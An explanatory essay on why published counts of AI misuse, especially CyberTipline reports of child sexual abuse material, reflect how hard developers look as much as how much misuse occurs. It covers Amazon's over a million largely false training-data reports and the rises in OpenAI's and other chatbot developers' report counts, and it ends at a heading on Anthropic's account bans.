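# How to read AI misuse statistics when the count depends on how hard a developer looks

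## What a count of reported misuse measures

AI misuse statistics are figures on the use of AI systems for harmful or forbidden purposes, such as fraud, planning violence or making child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Developers publish some of them, and the bodies that receive developers' reports publish others. A figure may be the number of accounts a developer banned over six months, criminal operations its investigators broke up, or reports it sent to the authorities. In each case, someone first had to notice the misuse, so the figure rises with the amount of misuse, the effort the developer puts into finding it, and the developer's readiness to report what it finds.

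The fullest public counts concern the sexual exploitation of children. They come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private American non-profit funded mostly by the federal government. Since 1998 it has run the CyberTipline, where companies and members of the public report suspected exploitation. NCMEC's staff sort the reports and share them with police in the United States and abroad. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 21.3 million reports arrived in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. US law requires a company to report such material once it becomes aware of it. The law does not require companies to search for the material, as NCMEC (2023) notes in its *CyberTipline 2022 Report*, and it does not specify what a report must contain.

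Report counts vary enormously between companies. NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) lists 25,497 reports from Amazon Photos, 267 from Apple, and one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 filed any reports in 2025, so most companies that could file do not appear in such lists. If one AI developer reports thousands of cases and another reports none, a reader cannot tell from the counts alone whether the first has a serious problem among its users, or has an ordinary problem and a good search team while the second never checks.

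*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) surveyed the disclosures of 16 US-based platforms and found that nearly all of them scan user uploads against databases of known abuse images. Apple was one of the few exceptions, which probably partly explains its low figure. NCMEC warns that a company's numbers may be higher because it makes "robust efforts to identify and remove abusive content".

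### From an act to a published number

If a user describes to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, a plan to attack a colleague, that act adds one to the *true incidence*, the number of acts of misuse that took place, whether or not anyone noticed. OpenAI's own count can include the act only if its systems examine the conversation. The share of activity that a developer examines at all is its *coverage*. A developer might, for instance, check every message in its consumer app but very little of the traffic that other businesses send to its models through their own software. Any count based on the developer's own checks would then miss misuse in the unexamined traffic, however good those checks are.

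If the conversation is in the examined part, an automated classifier still has to flag it. *Sensitivity* is the share of misuse in the examined activity that the checks catch. A user who spreads the plan over weeks of indirect messages will be harder to catch than one who names a victim and a date. Coverage times sensitivity gives the *detection rate*, the share of all misuse that the developer catches.

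The classifier will also flag harmless conversations. People write about violence in fictional, historical and political ways, as OpenAI notes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). A novelist's murder scene can look much like a plan. If the classifier flags it, the scene is a *false positive*, an item flagged or reported as misuse that isn't misuse. *Precision* is the share of flagged or reported items that are misuse.

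At OpenAI, trained staff review the automated flags in context, and the company notifies law enforcement when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, as Rijo (2026) describes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. A real case can go unreported to police at this stage. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026) describes one in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*. In June 2025, OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and suspended the account, but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI says the conversations met its standard for suspension but not its higher internal standard for contacting police. Plaintiffs allege that the safety team recommended a report and management overruled it; the company denies that particular executives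 were involved in the decision. A count of suspended accounts would include an account like this one, but a count of police referrals would not.

The last step is publication. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo listed what the disclosure left out: which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests, the total for any earlier quarter, and how many users or conversations the referrals came from. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not yet committed to particular metrics.

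*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar path for public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news stories, as a funnel with six filters. A harm must occur in a detectable form, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it must be created and survive. That record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. Biases at the filters multiply, so a modest change at every filter would change the final number a great deal. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, fewer than 2 in 100 would pass all six. For a developer's own count, one company controls nearly all the filters. It decides what to scan, where to set the classifier's threshold, when to call the police and which totals to release.

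The number of reports can also differ from the number of acts. OpenAI says in its child-safety report for the first half of 2025 that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that its total includes supplemental reports. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports and 126,226 pieces of content for January to June 2026, so reports slightly outnumbered items. The difference is sometimes larger. The video site Pornhub said that in 2020 it had sent the same reports to NCMEC several times out of caution. Based on the gap Grimm calculated between the two sets of figures, NCMEC's count for that year was about three times Pornhub's own.

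### The arithmetic of two developers

Leaving duplicates aside, a short formula connects the published count to the misuse behind it:

**C = r × (N × s × d + F)**

C is the published count, N the true incidence, s coverage and d sensitivity, so N × s × d is the number of real cases the developer catches. F is the number of false positives among its flags, and r is the share of flags it reports. The formula simplifies by applying the same r to real cases and false positives. Competent reviewers discard a larger share of the false positives, so real cases make up a larger share of the reports than of the flags.

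Suppose Developer A examines nearly all its traffic and reports everything it flags, while Developer B examines 2% of its traffic and reports 40% of what it flags.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidence (N) | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Coverage (s) | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity (d) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Detection rate (s × d) | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Real cases caught | 5,400 | 500 |
| False positives (F) | 600 | 0 |
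| Share of flags reported (r) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Published count (C) | 6,000 | 200 |

Developer A reports 30 times as many cases as Developer B, though it has only a fifth as much misuse. Their classifiers have close sensitivities, and almost all of the difference comes from coverage and willingness to report. Developer A's count includes 54% of its real cases and Developer B's includes 0.4%, a ratio of 135 to 1. Because Developer A has a fifth as much misuse, it reports 27 times as many real cases as Developer B. Developer A's 600 false positives raise the ratio of total reported cases to 30.

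Developer B also has better precision, since all the misuse it reports is real, compared with nine in ten reports at Developer A. A critic who looked only at precision would again prefer Developer B, even though it misses 99 per cent of the misuse on its service.

Now put the reader back in the usual position, with the published count and nothing else. Rearranging the formula gives

**N = (C / r − F) / (s × d)**

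and all four of the quantities on the right other than C are missing. Take the count of 200. With Developer B's effort behind it, it means 50,000 acts of misuse. With Developer A's coverage and sensitivity, every flag reported and no false positives, it means about 370. If all 200 reports were false alarms, it is compatible with no misuse whatever. A count of zero is no more informative, since a coverage of zero produces it at any level of misuse.

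If outsiders could check a developer's reports and establish their precision, the number of real cases among them would be a lower bound on the true incidence, provided nobody had counted the same act twice. That bound is 5,400 for Developer A, a bit over half the true figure, and 200 for Developer B, where the true figure is 250 times higher. Precision alone gives no upper bound on N. Criminologists have long used the term "dark figure" for the cases missing from such a count, the offences that never enter official records.

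Public health officials use the same two ratios and know that one is harder to measure than the other. The US CDC's guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance define sensitivity as the proportion of cases that a system detects, and "predictive value positive" (precision) as the proportion of reported cases that are real. Investigators can work out precision by following up the reported cases. To work out sensitivity, they also need to know about the cases the system missed, which the CDC says usually requires data from outside the system, such as medical records or disease registries. A developer's log of flagged conversations corresponds to the reported cases, so staff can't learn from it how much misuse the classifier missed, however carefully they review it.

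Very little of the missing information is public, even for child abuse material, where the reporting system is more than 25 years old. Grimm found no data on the rate of missed cases or on how common the material is on any platform, and only limited evidence on false positives. Three companies disclose how often they reverse content removals or account closures for child sexual exploitation. In 2023 Meta reversed 3.1 per cent of removals, Microsoft 1.1 per cent of account closures and Pinterest 12.8 per cent. These rates exclude wrong decisions that nobody contested, so the real error rates could be higher. Grimm also describes false positives at Discord, a chat service whose detection database included the harmless opening of a video that later turned abusive. Pranksters persuaded other users to post a still from the opening, and Discord's system automatically closed those users' accounts.

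In 2022, NCMEC classed 49 per cent of the industry's reports as "actionable", meaning that they contained enough detail for police to investigate, and the other 51 per cent as "informational". A report can be classed as informational because the company left out the user's details, or because the image is viral and has been reported many times before. Many informational reports may still concern real abuse, so the 51 per cent is not an error rate.

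The gap is wider for AI systems. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that nobody knows how many people use chatbots and image generators for prohibited purposes. They want developers to report how often they find each category of harm and explain how they define and detect it. Readers would then have at least a description of s and d alongside C.

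### Dividing by users

Mengesha and colleagues list three things that a raw count mixes together: how readily people observe and report incidents, how widely people use the system, and how often harm occurs per use. A service with a billion users will have more misuse than one with a million, so a raw count makes the larger service look worse because of its size. Dividing the count by the number of users corrects for this, but the result still mixes how readily people observe and report incidents with how often harm occurs per use.

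Suppose Developer A has 10 million users, Developer B has 50 million, and the true rate of misuse at each is one act per 1,000 users. Developer A reports 0.6 cases per 1,000 users and Developer B reports 0.004. Developer A's total count is 30 times Developer B's, but its rate per user is 150 times as high. Correcting for size makes the comparison worse because Developer B's larger user base had hidden part of the difference in how hard the two developers look for misuse.

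Dividing by the amount of use works well when the numerator depends little on how hard anyone looks for cases. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought support on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60 per cent to about a third. A count of reported cases would not have supported this comparison. They instead calculated the numerator from rates of good and bad responses that OpenAI had measured and published, which required the large assumption that other chatbots behave like OpenAI's.

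Mengesha and colleagues are less hopeful about deliberate misuse. Attackers do not declare themselves and nobody reports the attacks that fail, so the analyst lacks a reliable count of attacks and often a sensible total to divide it by. They applied their method to AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams and found both unclassifiable. Analysts would like to know the prevalence of misuse, meaning its share of all activity, and a developer can estimate that from a random sample of conversations without relying on its own flags.

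### Between developers and over time

A count of reported misuse can help track one developer's misuse from year to year even when it is useless for ranking two developers. If a developer keeps its coverage, sensitivity and reporting habits fixed, those factors cancel when one year's count is divided by another's. Even a large error doesn't distort the trend if it stays constant. The CDC similarly notes that a disease surveillance system with low sensitivity can still be useful for following trends "as long as the sensitivity remains reasonably constant over time". Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to levels because stable biases drop out under a fixed measurement protocol. These factors don't cancel in a comparison of Developer A with Developer B, because they differ between the two. Medical researchers found the same problem when they compared hospitals that test their patients at different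 rates, and named it surveillance bias.

False positives slightly distort even a reliable trend. If misuse at Developer A rose by 20 per cent while its false alarms stayed at 600, the published count would rise by 18 per cent, which is a tolerable error. Changes in effort can distort the trend much more. If Developer B raised its coverage from 2 per cent to 20 per cent in a year when misuse on its service fell by half, its published count would rise from 200 to 1,000. A newspaper could truthfully report a fivefold increase in the count even though misuse had halved.

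These factors are not very constant in the CyberTipline figures. Between 2024 and 2025, reports of online enticement of children rose by 158 per cent and reports of child sex trafficking by 323 per cent. NCMEC links both increases to the REPORT Act, a 2024 US law that first required companies to report these two offences, as they already had to report CSAM. In the formula, the law raised r. Reports of "sadistic online exploitation", in which violent online groups push children into harming themselves and others, rose by more than 125 per cent, which NCMEC attributes largely to better reporting by industry. Definitions also change. Meta's count of images and videos removed for child sexual exploitation jumped in the second quarter of 2021. Grimm eventually found the explanation in a document that Meta's transparency report did not mention, which showed that the company had begun to include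 the sexualisation of children and inappropriate interactions with them. When a disease count changes, the CDC advises investigators to look early for artefacts of this sort, such as a new test, heightened awareness or a different method of collection.

Informed readers have interpreted the long rise in the CyberTipline total differently. Thorn's *New report shows an increased effort by tech companies to detect CSAM* presents the 2021 figures as evidence of greater effort, although Thorn, a non-profit that builds detection tools, also believed that the underlying problem was still growing. A year later, NCMEC wrote that the data proves "the problem continues to grow". Grimm considers growth in social media accounts the likely main cause, but he also found that reports per 1,000 accounts rose from about one to almost eight over a decade. Growth in accounts cannot explain that increase, and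 it could have contributed more to the total than the increase in reports per account only if the number of accounts grew more than eightfold in the same decade. Wider scanning, looser flagging or more abuse per user could each have raised the number of reports per account. Grimm leaves the cause open and calls finding it "critical future work".

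## Amazon's 1.1 million reports of abuse material in 2025

Reports connected to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, grew far faster in 2025 than the rest of the CyberTipline total. NCMEC received 4,700 of them in 2023, when it began tracking them, and 67,000 in 2024. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that 485,000 had arrived in the first half of that year. The story, which The Star reprinted as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), described them as reports of "AI-generated CSAM". Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, or 78 per cent. OpenAI had filed 75,000, and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had filed fewer than 30.

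Amazon's reports came almost entirely from an automated check of images collected from the public web. None concerned anything an AI system had made, and 99.6 per cent did not concern abuse material at all. It took nine months for all of this to come out, and the reporting figures alone wrongly made Amazon's AI products look like by far the largest source of new abuse imagery.

### How the figure spread

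A day after its story, the Times ran a correction saying that the 485,000 reports covered attempts to create material with AI as well as material that AI had generated. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes the correction, which was still wrong about most of the reports. Other outlets had already repeated the number. Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* (2025), for example, presented it as a count of AI-generated material.

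In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gave a total of 440,419 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, up from 6,835 in the first half of 2024. It did not break down the total or explain why it was lower than the one in the Times. The two sets of figures are inconsistent, because subtracting Amazon's 380,000 reports from NCMEC's total leaves about 60,000 for all other companies combined, fewer than the Times attributed to OpenAI alone.

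On March 2, 2026, Grassley (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to NCMEC that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing" and cited the figure of 440,419. His letter also cites, in a footnote, the news investigation that had by then explained most of that count.

Earlier statements had hinted that the number of reports might reflect how hard Amazon was looking. NCMEC's John Shehan told the Times in July that the companies filing the most reports typically look more proactively. Amazon had also disclosed in its report on abuse material for 2024 that it had automatically detected and reported 30,744 pieces of content as part of its commitment to safeguard its "LLM datasets", the data used to train language models, and to host models responsibly. When the Times asked for comment, Amazon pointed to its published reports. But a surge in AI-generated abuse material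 was plausible in July 2025, partly because the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit whose analysts assess abuse imagery, had just announced that it had found 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in six months, compared with two a year earlier.

### From known images to false alarms

Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) gave the first real explanation on January 29, 2026. Developers train AI models on large collections of text and images, many copied from public websites, and Amazon was checking such a collection before using it. In the full story, reprinted as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a spokesperson said a detection tool had compared the content with a database of known abuse material involving real victims. None of Amazon's reports were of AI-generated material, and the company knew of no case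 in which its models had produced any. The spokesperson also said Amazon used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives".

Most readers focused on the part about known images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies the reporting system, wrote the same day that all 380,000 reports had flagged known CSAM. She added a note about the false positives a day later, when she realized they were important. Techdirt also described the reports as overwhelmingly known CSAM, but warned that many might not be CSAM at all.

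Amazon's later review has overtaken the January account. In a letter to Grassley dated April 22, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had filed 1,098,047 reports from the scan over the whole of 2025. Human reviewers had since confirmed 4,376 of them as CSAM, and the company had retracted the other 1,093,671. The precision of the reports was therefore

**4,376 / 1,098,047 = 0.0040, or 0.40 per cent,**

which is one real case in about 251 reports. So it is no longer right to say that Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of known abuse images. It reported a few thousand, along with more than a million images that were something else.

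The retraction transforms Amazon's record. The company's annual reports give these totals, with the 2025 figures before and after review:

| | 2024 | 2025, as filed | 2025, after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related automated detection | 30,744 | 1,098,047 | 4,376 |
| Amazon Photos | 30,778 | 21,437 | 21,437 |
| All Amazon reports | 64,195 | 1,120,171 | 26,500 |

Amazon's reports either rose seventeenfold or fell by 59 per cent between 2024 and 2025, depending on which 2025 column one uses. The 59 per cent fall is not quite a fair comparison, because the 2024 column includes automated reports that Amazon's published review did not cover. If only 0.40 per cent of those were real as well, the 2024 total drops to about 33,600 and the fall shrinks to 21 per cent. The Amazon Photos count is steadier because human reviewers verify each match before Amazon reports it.

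### Why almost every report was wrong

To match images against a database, companies turn each image into a short code, called a hash, and compare the codes. An exact hash changes completely if someone crops or resizes the picture, so companies often use hashes that stay similar when the picture does. They then choose how different two codes can be and still count as a match. Amazon chose a loose threshold, which catches more altered copies of abuse images than a strict one but also matches harmless pictures whose codes happen to be close.

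Even so, the detector was seldom wrong about any single image. Amazon says in its 2025 report that it scanned billions of pieces of content. If it scanned two billion, the lowest number that "billions" allows, the scan raised false alarms on about 547 images per million and found about two real abuse images per million. Two real cases among some 549 alarms gives the precision of 0.4 per cent. For half of its reports to be right, Amazon would have had to cut false alarms to about two per million, a roughly 250-fold reduction.

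Low precision matters little when the aim is to clean a training set. Amazon discarded 1.1 million items out of billions, at most about one in 1,800, and caught thousands of images that it had every reason to keep out. Precision matters more when the same list goes to a body that works with the police, because each false alarm takes up someone's attention. Amazon used one threshold for both purposes, with no human review before reporting. It could have kept the loose threshold for deleting images and had people check the matches before reporting them, as it already did in Amazon Photos.

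The law gives companies a reason to skip that step. A company faces criminal and reputational penalties for missing a case, but nothing comparable for reporting too much. Techdirt points out that these penalties push platforms to over-report, as banks do with suspicious transactions.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes, so it could not have caught the error by looking at them. For the same reason, the 99.60 per cent figure comes from Amazon's own review, which outsiders cannot repeat using the retracted reports.

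### One checkbox

The loose threshold led to the large number of reports, and the CyberTipline's reporting form led the public to take them for AI-generated images. The form has a single box marked "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* quotes the technical documentation, under which a company should tick the box if it believes the file contains AI-generated content. In practice, companies tick it when they report a new image made by a model, a written request for such an image, a known abuse image that a user tried to upload with a prompt, or, in Amazon's case, a match in training data. They can specify which in a free-text field, but they don't have to.

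NCMEC knew about the ambiguity. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had interviewed its staff in February 2025 for a study of AI-generated CSAM, one of 52 interviews described in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. They also found that platforms were confident they could detect AI-generated material, but not all of them consistently labeled it as AI-generated when they reported it, she wrote in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025). The number of ticked boxes therefore includes many reports without AI-generated material and omits some that have it, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of reports with such material.

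Even someone who followed NCMEC's statements closely would still have been misled. In March 2025 its chief executive told the Senate that reports with an AI connection had risen by 1,325 per cent in 2024. *Testimony of Michelle DeLaune* (2025) then lists the ways offenders use the technology: getting a chatbot to play a child in a sexual conversation, asking for instructions on how to groom or abuse children, generating images from text, and altering either abuse images or innocent photographs. These are all things a person does with an AI tool. The list does not include a developer checking its own training data, although Amazon AI Services, the account Amazon uses for the scan, had filed 30,759 reports in 2024.

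Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations. She thought Amazon should not have knowingly flooded NCMEC with reports that were "useless at best and false positives at worst", and could have prevented the confusion at the outset with two sentences about what it was scanning and how. NCMEC controlled the form and had released the half-year figure without saying what it contained. She also wondered why nobody had asked sooner, when Amazon AI Services had gone from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000.

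NCMEC answered within a day. It said it was at an early stage of a multi-year overhaul of the reporting system, which would allow more detailed reports. But companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to supply, so the quality of the reports would still depend on what they included. NCMEC wrote of Amazon, "They choose not to give detail." It had learned of the false positives only the week before.

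Amazon gives a different account. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it told NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the channel, that the reports would not be actionable because the data came from third parties. Amazon also said it used a separate channel to avoid diluting its other reports. Both accounts can be true, because Amazon could have warned NCMEC about missing details without warning it about false positives. If Amazon's account is accurate, though, NCMEC had some idea before the July headlines that the channel carried the results of a data scan.

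On the evidence, NCMEC is right that a better form would not have prevented the false alarms. Pfefferkorn is also right that adding one box to the form, for matches in training data, would have prevented the headlines, which a fix for the false alarms would not have done.

### What the other AI-related reports were

NCMEC finally published a breakdown on March 31, 2026, in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). For the whole of 2025 it had received more than 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI:

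| What the reports concerned | Reports, at least |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, no actionable information | 1,100,000 |
| CSAM in training data, from other companies | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it by uploading images and using text prompts | 30,000 |
| Users altering or manipulating CSAM files with AI tools, without prompts | 145,000 |
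| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 |

The rows add up to about 1.43 million, so about 70,000 reports are missing from the list. Of the 330,000 that did not come from Amazon's scan, only about 2 per cent clearly involved a user who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material.

NCMEC's annual CyberTipline report gives a larger figure of more than 182,000 reports, excluding Amazon's, that "involved offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. This total is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. The last makes up four-fifths of it, so the total's meaning depends largely on what those 145,000 reports were. NCMEC described them in March as users altering or manipulating files. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*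 (2026) summarizes the same data but describes users who "engage with or alter" a file.

A person might upload a known abuse image to a chatbot, type nothing, and get a refusal. That person has engaged with the file, so the case fits the Senate's wording. It would not count under NCMEC's March wording, because nobody altered anything, and it fits "attempting to generate" only if the person meant the upload as a request. All three descriptions cover serious crimes against real children, but they support very different statements about AI. The total is 37,000 if none of the 145,000 was an attempt to make new material, and 182,000 if all of them were. The 133,000 unclear reports could raise either figure.

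The breakdown also corrects an impression from January's news. The director of the CyberTipline, Fallon McNulty, had said that apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were very few. The 7,000 fits that conclusion, but 330,000 AI-related reports from other sources is not a small volume. McNulty may have meant only reports about training data. But according to the same story, other companies had made "a handful of reports" of that kind, while NCMEC's list has more than 12,000. Bloomberg found that Google and OpenAI had reported suspected material from their training data. Anthropic said it had searched and had reported none.

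If those 12,000 reports are mostly correct, the other companies together reported nearly three times as much real material from training data as Amazon did, even though Amazon filed about 90 times as many reports.

AI-generated abuse material probably did grow in 2025, though the 485,000 figure was never good evidence of it. If Amazon ticked the AI box on all its reports from the scan in 2024, the rest of the industry filed about 36,000 AI-related reports that year and some nine times as many in 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation provides better evidence because its staff look at the material themselves. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* counts 3,443 photorealistic AI-generated videos in 2025, against 13 in 2024. That count still depends on where the analysts look, but it doesn't include a million false alarms. The amount found is also much smaller than the headlines suggested.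 The foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* puts the 2025 total at 8,029 realistic images and videos and calls this a relatively small proportion of the foundation's reports.

### What the scan did find

The largest AI-related count of 2025 resulted from how Amazon chose to clean a dataset. If Amazon had not scanned the dataset, it would have filed about 22,000 reports instead of 1.12 million. The 4,376 real images were on public websites before Amazon copied them, and no user of its AI products was involved. The images are therefore not misuse of an AI system, and the count does not show how people used Amazon's AI products.

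Without the scan, though, Amazon's models might have been worse. Training on abuse images could make a model better at sexualising photographs of real children, and it keeps the victims' pictures in circulation. The scan removed 4,376 confirmed images before they could have either effect. The collection held at least that many, since a tool that looks for known images cannot recognise new ones. Pfefferkorn gives Amazon credit for removing them, which seems deserved.

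Amazon deserves only limited credit, because removing an image from its copy leaves the original online. McNulty said that NCMEC could do nothing with reports that gave no source. When NCMEC knows where an image is, it can ask the site to take it down, and in 2025 the sites it notified did so in 2.6 days on average. Amazon did not pass on the web addresses it had for the confirmed images until after its review. Until then, NCMEC could not tell the real cases from the false alarms.

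### The Senate inquiry and its effect on later counts

Grassley wrote to NCMEC in March, and its reply criticised eight companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and xAI. Together, the eight had filed more than 17 million reports in 2025, or 81 per cent of the total. NCMEC wrote that many companies "regularly tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions lack basic information. None of Amazon's 1.1 million reports was actionable. Only 4 per cent of reports from Grindr, a dating app, had any location information, down from 35 per cent in 2024. TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation. In April Grassley asked all eight companies for an explanation. Meta (2026) replied that it was disappointed by how NCMEC had described its reporting.

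By August, NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved. Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, and includes each file and its source address, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). TikTok and Discord had reduced irrelevant reports. Grindr had resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better location data and promised to resubmit another 54,000. In June, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to break down the AI-related reports it passes to American police by enticement, CSAM and sex trafficking.

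These changes make the reports more useful and the yearly totals harder to compare. If Amazon scans the same amount of data in 2026 and finds the same number of real images, its count from the scan will drop by more than 99 per cent. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*, Discord told the committee it would combine its reports into 12-hour batches to avoid duplicates, and Roblox said it would change its threshold to file fewer reports that police cannot use. Both companies' counts could fall even if users' behaviour stays the same. Grindr's count could rise if NCMEC counts the resubmitted reports again.

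Amazon's reports inflate the 2025 baseline. In its annual report, NCMEC counts Amazon's 1.1 million among the 1.5 million AI-related reports and notes that they were not actionable, but does not mention that nearly all were false. They also make up about 5 per cent of the 21.3 million reports of every kind, so anyone who compares 2026 with that total will see a fall of about a million reports that is unrelated to any change in child abuse.

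## OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: why their counts rose

Chatbot developers also file reports about their own users, and those counts come closer to measuring misuse than the count from Amazon's scan of training data. They have also risen steeply. OpenAI filed 947 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2024 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, filed over 127,000 in the first sixteen weeks of 2026, more than OpenAI filed in six months. Anthropic filed 15,079 in the first half of 2026 and closed 11.4 million accounts.

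The companies have disclosed some details of their methods and units along with the totals. Readers can use these details to estimate how much of each rise was not caused by users behaving worse, though they can seldom identify all of it.

### OpenAI's 79-fold rise

OpenAI's reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 a year later, a 79-fold increase. TechStory gives the company's explanations. Spokesperson Gaby Raila said OpenAI had invested heavily in the second half of 2024 in its capacity to review and act on reports, because they were growing quickly along with its user base. OpenAI executive Nick Turley said ChatGPT's weekly users had quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI had also added image uploads to more of its products.

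If the new users behaved about as well as the old ones, fourfold growth in users explains a factor of four in the 79-fold rise. Better detection, new features and changes in behaviour must together explain the remaining factor of about 20.

A good part of that 20 is an effect of the unit. OpenAI's 947 reports in 2024 concerned 3,252 pieces of content, or 3.4 pieces per report. Its 75,027 reports in 2025 concerned 74,559 pieces, about one per report. Content rose 23-fold while reports rose 79-fold, so the whole rise splits into

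**79 ≈ 4 × 3.5 × 5.7**

where 4 is the growth in users, 3.5 is the increase in reports per piece of content, and 5.7 is what remains. OpenAI may have begun to file a separate report for each image, or users may have uploaded fewer images at a time.

The remainder shrinks further if misuse grows with the number of messages rather than the number of users. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI systems, puts the growth in daily ChatGPT messages from 2024 to 2025 at 5.8-fold.

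| | Rise in the count | Left after fourfold growth in users | Left after 5.8-fold growth in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 79 | 20 | 14 |
| Pieces of content | 23 | 5.7 | 4.0 |

The last column is approximate because the message figures and the reports cover slightly different periods. The lower row is fairer, since bundling the same images differently doesn't change the misuse. Growth therefore probably leaves a rise of about four- to sixfold unexplained, which is still large.

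More reviewers could explain some of the rise even if misuse and the classifiers did not change. If flags arrive faster than staff can read them, the number of reports depends on how many staff there are, and hiring raises r, the share of flags that a company reports. OpenAI has not said how long its review queue was in early 2024.

Image uploads are harder to classify as a cause because they increased both misuse and detection. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), some users upload abuse images and ask ChatGPT to describe them in detail, or include them in sexual roleplay. This misuse was impossible before ChatGPT accepted images, so earlier counts could not include it. Uploads are also easier to detect than written requests, which need interpretation. OpenAI compares uploads with hashes of known abuse images and runs a classifier from Thorn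 on the rest to look for new ones.

OpenAI's child safety team reports uploads and requests, including requests that the model refuses, so its count is closer to a measure of attempts than of harmful outputs. If ChatGPT got better at refusing, it would produce less abusive text and fewer abusive images, but the number of reports could stay the same.

The next rise was much smaller. Reports and pieces of content each grew by 69 per cent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. OpenAI gives no reason on its transparency page, but growth of about two-thirds in the use of its products would alone be enough to explain the rise.

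### What a new classifier does to the count

OpenAI released a new image classifier in November 2026 and offered it free to vetted organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in a test on images uploaded by users, the company estimated the new tool would flag 48 per cent fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones. If flags fall to 52 per cent of their previous number and the tool finds the same number of abusive images, precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

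A company that published its flag count would see it fall by nearly half after such a change. OpenAI's report count should change much less if its reviewers were already discarding the false alarms. It could even rise, because reviewers with fewer flags to read can get through a larger share of them.

The release also came with a published record of what the classifier misses, which is rare in this field. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) reviewed the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's training, test results and weaknesses, in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The main signal caught about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images that the test data tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups.

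The formula earlier treated sensitivity as a single number for each developer. In practice it is an average over the images that the developer's users upload, so two companies with the same classifier and equal amounts of abuse on their services could report different totals. If the test images resemble real uploads, their counts would also understate the abuse of Black children relative to other children. Rodriguez and colleagues could not tell whether competing classifiers do better, because the makers of those classifiers publish no such cards. They rightly credit OpenAI for making the disparity visible, since OpenAI would otherwise look like the only developer with one.

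OpenAI changed its response to users at the same time. In 2025 it wrote that it reported and banned anyone who tried to generate or upload abuse material. ChatGPT now interrupts with a warning when a user tries to find such material, and OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Newsroom America adds that OpenAI may close the account or report the user to the authorities after repeated violations. If OpenAI used to report some of these attempts the first time, its count will now fall, even if just as many people try.

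### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

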